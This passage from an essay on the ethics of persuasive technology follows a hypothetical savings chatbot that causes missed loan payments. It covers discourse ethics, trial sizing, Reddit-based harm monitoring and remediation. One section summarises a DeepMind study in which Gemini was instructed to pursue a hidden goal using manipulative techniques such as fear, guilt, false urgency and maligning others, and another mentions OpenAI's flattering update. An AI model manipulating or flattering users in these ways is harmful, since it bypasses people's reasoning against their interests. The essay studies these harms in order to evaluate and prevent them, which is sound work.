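A team can also examine how its system tries to persuade people. Discourse ethics, which Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed, holds that people should settle questions about values by exchanging reasons that everyone involved can challenge. Spahn's *Moralische Maschinen?* (2011) applies this to persuasive technology and separates whether a goal is moral from whether the method of persuasion is acceptable. One of Spahn's examples is a Honda dashboard on which little plants grow when the driver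 saves fuel. Saving fuel is a good goal, but the driver has no way to exchange reasons with the display.

Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, turn the idea into guidance for designers. They call communication symmetrical if each side can weigh the other's reasons, reply, and perhaps change the other's mind. A direction sign allows no reply, but this is harmless because the sign only informs. A device designed to change someone's behaviour without allowing a reply treats that person as an instrument. Designers should therefore rely on sound arguments, leave room for criticism, and build products that adapt when a user disagrees. They should also promote only values that users share, or would share if fully rational, a rule Nickel and Spahn call the sincerity requirement.

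To apply these guidelines, a reviewer needs to see the system's messages and be able to reply to them. The reviewer can then list the points where users cannot respond or the system ignores what they say. With the savings chatbot, the reviewer might say that the loan payment is due on Friday and see whether the chatbot drops its suggestion or just argues again for saving.

*Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate?* raises the objection that most persuasive technologies don't give reasons or take part in real discourse. This objection is strong for a blinking seat-belt light. A language model does give reasons and accept replies, but if its instructions never let it abandon its target, the conversation only appears symmetrical.

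A more serious limit is that the guidelines deal with how the persuasion works much more than with its results. A user could agree with sound reasons for saving and then miss a payment that neither the user nor the designer had thought about. Designers applying the phrase "would share if they were fully rational" could also mistake their own values for other people's. Nickel and Spahn admit that it is very hard for a designer to anticipate what users will want in every situation, so they prefer products that can adjust.

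### Asking the people affected

Designers can rely less on guesswork if they ask the people their product may affect. In *Design methods for ethical persuasive computing*, Davis (2009) recommends two established approaches for persuasive technology. In participatory design, future users help to make the product, and in value sensitive design, designers study the needs and values of everyone it may affect. Davis later tried participatory design at a college EcoHouse. In *Early experiences with participation in persuasive technology design*, Davis advises designers to start with participants who want to change and to pay attention to who has power over whom.

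Verbeek proposes adapting constructive technology assessment, a method in which users, pressure groups, companies and designers meet while the design can still change. Verbeek argues that the method usually pays too little attention to how the product itself will affect behaviour, so the participants should carry out the mediation analysis together. This also answers critics who fear that engineers will steer the public without democratic control.

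If the savings company invited a debt adviser or a courier whose pay changes every week to one such meeting, either would probably raise the problem of loan dates within minutes. Davis's advice to begin with people who want change is sensible for a first project, but people who are keen to save, and can afford to, are the least likely to come to harm. Review can also take too long. Knowles and Davis (2017) warn in *Is sustainability a special case for persuasion?* that with a problem as complex as climate change, these approaches can leave designers stuck in "analysis paralysis".

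### Whether anticipation is guesswork

All of these methods depend on people imagining what will happen. Verbeek concedes that nobody can fully predict how a product will influence people, but argues that designers can still make well-informed, rational conjectures. Some side effects are easy to foresee. For example, people who move money out of an account may later find too little in it.

A more practical reply is that guessing helps the company decide what to measure. If nobody at the savings company suspects a link with missed payments, nobody will ask trial participants for their loan records, and the trial will show only that people save more. A wrong guess matters less, since it usually means only that the company collects some extra data and finds no harm. The sceptic is right about effects that nobody imagines, and to find those, a company has to keep watching after release.

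### Trials large enough to find the harm

The company can test its guess with a randomised trial among volunteers. It should first write down which harms it will measure, over what period, and what result would make it stop. Otherwise a team eager to launch can find a reason to discount a bad figure. The Perth researchers who tested the crying doll had planned to look only for a fall in pregnancies, although a rise was the result that mattered most.

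The trial also has to be large enough. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two groups would rarely miss exactly the same number of payments. The standard error measures how much the gap between them typically varies by chance. With n users in each group, and true rates of 5 and 8 per cent, it is

SE = √(0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.08 × 0.92 / n)

With 200 users per group, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the real rise of 3 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually require a difference of about 2 standard errors before they call it significant.

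| Users in each group | Expected missed payments, without and with the chatbot | Size of the real rise | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 and 16 | 1.2 standard errors | About 23% |
| 1,000 | 50 and 80 | 2.7 standard errors | About 78% |

After the smaller trial, the company would probably announce that it had found no significant increase in missed payments. That would be true but would tell users very little, because even if the trial found the real gap of 3 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of nearly 8. The same trial would easily detect the extra saving, which affects more than half of users. Small trials are therefore biased in favour of release when a product's benefits are common and its harms are rare.

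Some people may object to exposing 1,000 users to a suspected harm. In the larger trial, the chatbot would cause about 30 extra missed payments, and the company could promise in advance to refund the £4,500. If the company released the chatbot without finding the problem, the chatbot would cause 3,000 extra missed payments in the first month.

### Looking at the right people for long enough

Suppose a fifth of users have irregular pay and account for all the extra missed payments. Their monthly rate of missed payments rises from 10 to 25 per cent, while everyone else's stays at 3.75 per cent. A trial with 200 of these users in each group would show a gap of about 4 standard errors, so it would almost certainly detect the increase. It would be more likely to do so than a trial with 1,000 people per group drawn from all users.

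The company should choose such groups in advance, and the stakeholder table is a good source. If it waits for the results and then compares 20 unrelated groups, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. To analyse subgroups, the company also has to know who is vulnerable, which may mean asking people about their debts or health. Some will refuse, and the company will have to protect the answers it gets.

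Side effects can also take time to appear. In the first month, many users may still have enough in their current accounts to cover the loan, and the missed payments might begin only in the third. To catch a delayed effect, the company could keep 5,000 randomly chosen applicants on a waiting list for a year and compare them with people who got the chatbot at once. About 3,000 of those waiting would miss out on saving £20 a month, but the group would also have about 150 fewer missed payments a month.

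A waiting list has to start before people use the product, because taking the chatbot away later would not recreate the habits they would have had without it, just as switching off X's algorithm did not bring back users' old feeds. Comparisons also become less reliable the longer they run, as people on the waiting list download a rival app and users in financial trouble stop answering questions. The company should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who gave up, or the figures will leave out the worst cases. Once the evidence of harm is clear, the company can't justify continuing the comparison just to make the estimate more precise.

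### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

A company can also test whether its chatbot manipulates people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for this. The paper distinguishes the harm in the process of bypassing someone's reasoning, which is present even if the attempt fails, from any harm in the outcome.

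They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a set of information cards or exchange at least five rounds of messages with one of two versions of the model. The cards and both versions favoured one side. Both versions had a hidden goal, but only one was told to use manipulative techniques. The other was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or putting part of a bonus towards a donation or investment. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

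To measure the process, the team had another language model check the replies about public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had manipulative instructions, and in 8.8 per cent when it had no instructions to use them.

The manipulative version usually wasn't much more persuasive than the other version, which suggests that the manipulative techniques usually weren't what changed people's minds. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake money. It had a clearer advantage on health, where it reversed more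 people's views than the cards or the other version did.

Results also varied by technique. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. No technique was significantly associated with what participants did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how often it succeeds, so evaluators should measure both.

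The savings company could miss a problem if it measured only the chatbot's methods or only its effects on users. A chatbot that never applied pressure could still cause missed payments by giving people good reasons to save at the wrong time of the month. And one that constantly made users feel guilty would be treating them badly even if none of them saved more.

The measure of success has two weaknesses. It counts any change relative to the cards, including change that honest argument produced, and it makes the model look weaker on health because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The team kept the stakes low because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, but risking a £1 bonus on an imaginary fund is much less serious than missing a loan payment. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a company that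 tested only in Britain would know little about how its chatbot would affect people in India.

### Watching what users post

Trials measure the effects that their designers thought to look for. To find effects that nobody had specified in advance, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Looking back over the whole period, they found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

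They then tested whether a monitoring system, which they call PuLSE, could have detected the change at the time. The system first sorts early posts into recurring topics using a sparse autoencoder, which finds patterns in text without being given a list of topics. A language model describes each topic, and people choose which ones to watch. As new posts arrive, the system raises an alert if a watched topic has become more than 5 per cent more common than it used to be. It also learns a new set of topics whenever the old ones no longer describe the posts well, which happened three times in the three years. Most statistical tests will eventually give a false alarm if repeated every day. Dai and colleagues used a kind that allows for this, and limited the chance of ever giving a false alarm about the watched topics to 10 per cent.

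When PuLSE was later run on the old posts, its alert about therapy was dated 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI missed the warnings about its flattering update. OpenAI could have run a similar system on a public forum at little cost.

It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the alert. The researchers picked out the therapy topic by hand in 2026, when they already knew it was important. In 2024 it would have been one of 64 topics, and an alert about users' gratitude to ChatGPT would have come at about the same time. The quality of the topics also mattered a lot, because the system never raised an alert about therapy when it used the set it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts.

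Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and what they choose to post about may be very different from what they do most. That difference can be useful. According to figures that Dai and colleagues cite, only about 2 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters, yet in the week after GPT-5 came out, at least 30 per cent of the posts complaining about it involved emotional engagement. A company that looked only at the share of messages would have underestimated how much those conversations mattered to people. But more posts do not necessarily mean more harm, since about a fifth of the posts about therapy also described how ChatGPT had helped. An alert is a reason to investigate further with a trial or a survey.

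For the savings chatbot, public posts would be a poor source of evidence about side effects. If one in 500 users who missed a payment wrote about it, posts would rise from 10 to 16 a month, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Many people are ashamed of debt, and others would never connect a missed payment with an app that had helped them save. The company could learn far more from users' payment records, if users agreed to share them.

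### The fear of creating evidence

The company's lawyers may advise it not to look for side effects, since its own figures on missed payments may later appear in court, as Meta's research on teenagers did.

This is a real incentive, but ignorance protects a company less than its lawyers may hope. Courts can ask what the company should have known, and borrowers still have their bank statements. The claims also grow by about £450,000 a month while the company does not investigate. If it does investigate and finds harm, a court can treat the finding as evidence of care if the company fixed the problem within two weeks, or of disregard if it did nothing for a year.

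These replies work less well when outsiders would struggle to prove the harm, such as a slight loss of sleep or a gradual loss of trust, because the company may well be better off not knowing about it. Legislators can change that by requiring every company in a market to measure the same things, or by reducing penalties for companies that find a problem, report it and fix it quickly. Until they do, the incentive explains why companies avoid looking, but it doesn't justify that choice to the 3,000 people with missed payments.

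### What the savings company should do

Suppose the company discovers the missed payments, and who is missing them, only after release. Withdrawing the chatbot would end the harm at once, but would also take the chatbot away from 80,000 people with steady pay, who together save about £960,000 a month with its help and miss no more payments than before. A warning would keep those savings, but would rely on people in financial difficulty to read it, believe it and resist a chatbot designed to persuade them.

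A better choice is to restrict the chatbot now and redesign it. The company should stop it from urging people with irregular pay to save. This would prevent nearly all the extra missed payments and, if these people save at the same rate as everyone else, reduce saving by about £240,000 a month. The company should also tell them why it made the change and refund the charges. It should then make the chatbot check the date and size of the next loan payment, and never suggest a transfer that would leave too little to cover it.

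The company will need a new trial to find out whether the redesign works, and showing that a harm is gone takes more people than showing that it exists. To rule out a rise of more than about 2 points among users with irregular pay, the company would need roughly 1,700 of them in each group. It has 20,000 such users, so this is feasible.

The company can stop without anyone's permission, but to start again it needs the consent of the users with irregular pay, both for the trial and for the new version. The company should first tell them the figures, including that the old version led 15 more in every 100 people like them to miss a payment each month. The other 80,000 users cannot consent on their behalf, however much those users have saved. If a couple is repaying a loan together, both partners should agree.

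A user who agrees to save more has not agreed to fall behind on a loan as a result. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs sets three conditions for ethical persuasion by technology. The technology must not significantly block or burden people's options, people must know that it is influencing them and how, and the influence must serve their interests and their own goals. A clear explanation and a free choice would do much to meet the first two. If the new trial still shows a substantial rise in missed payments, the chatbot fails the third, and the company should withdraw it from these users even if some of them would agree to keep it.
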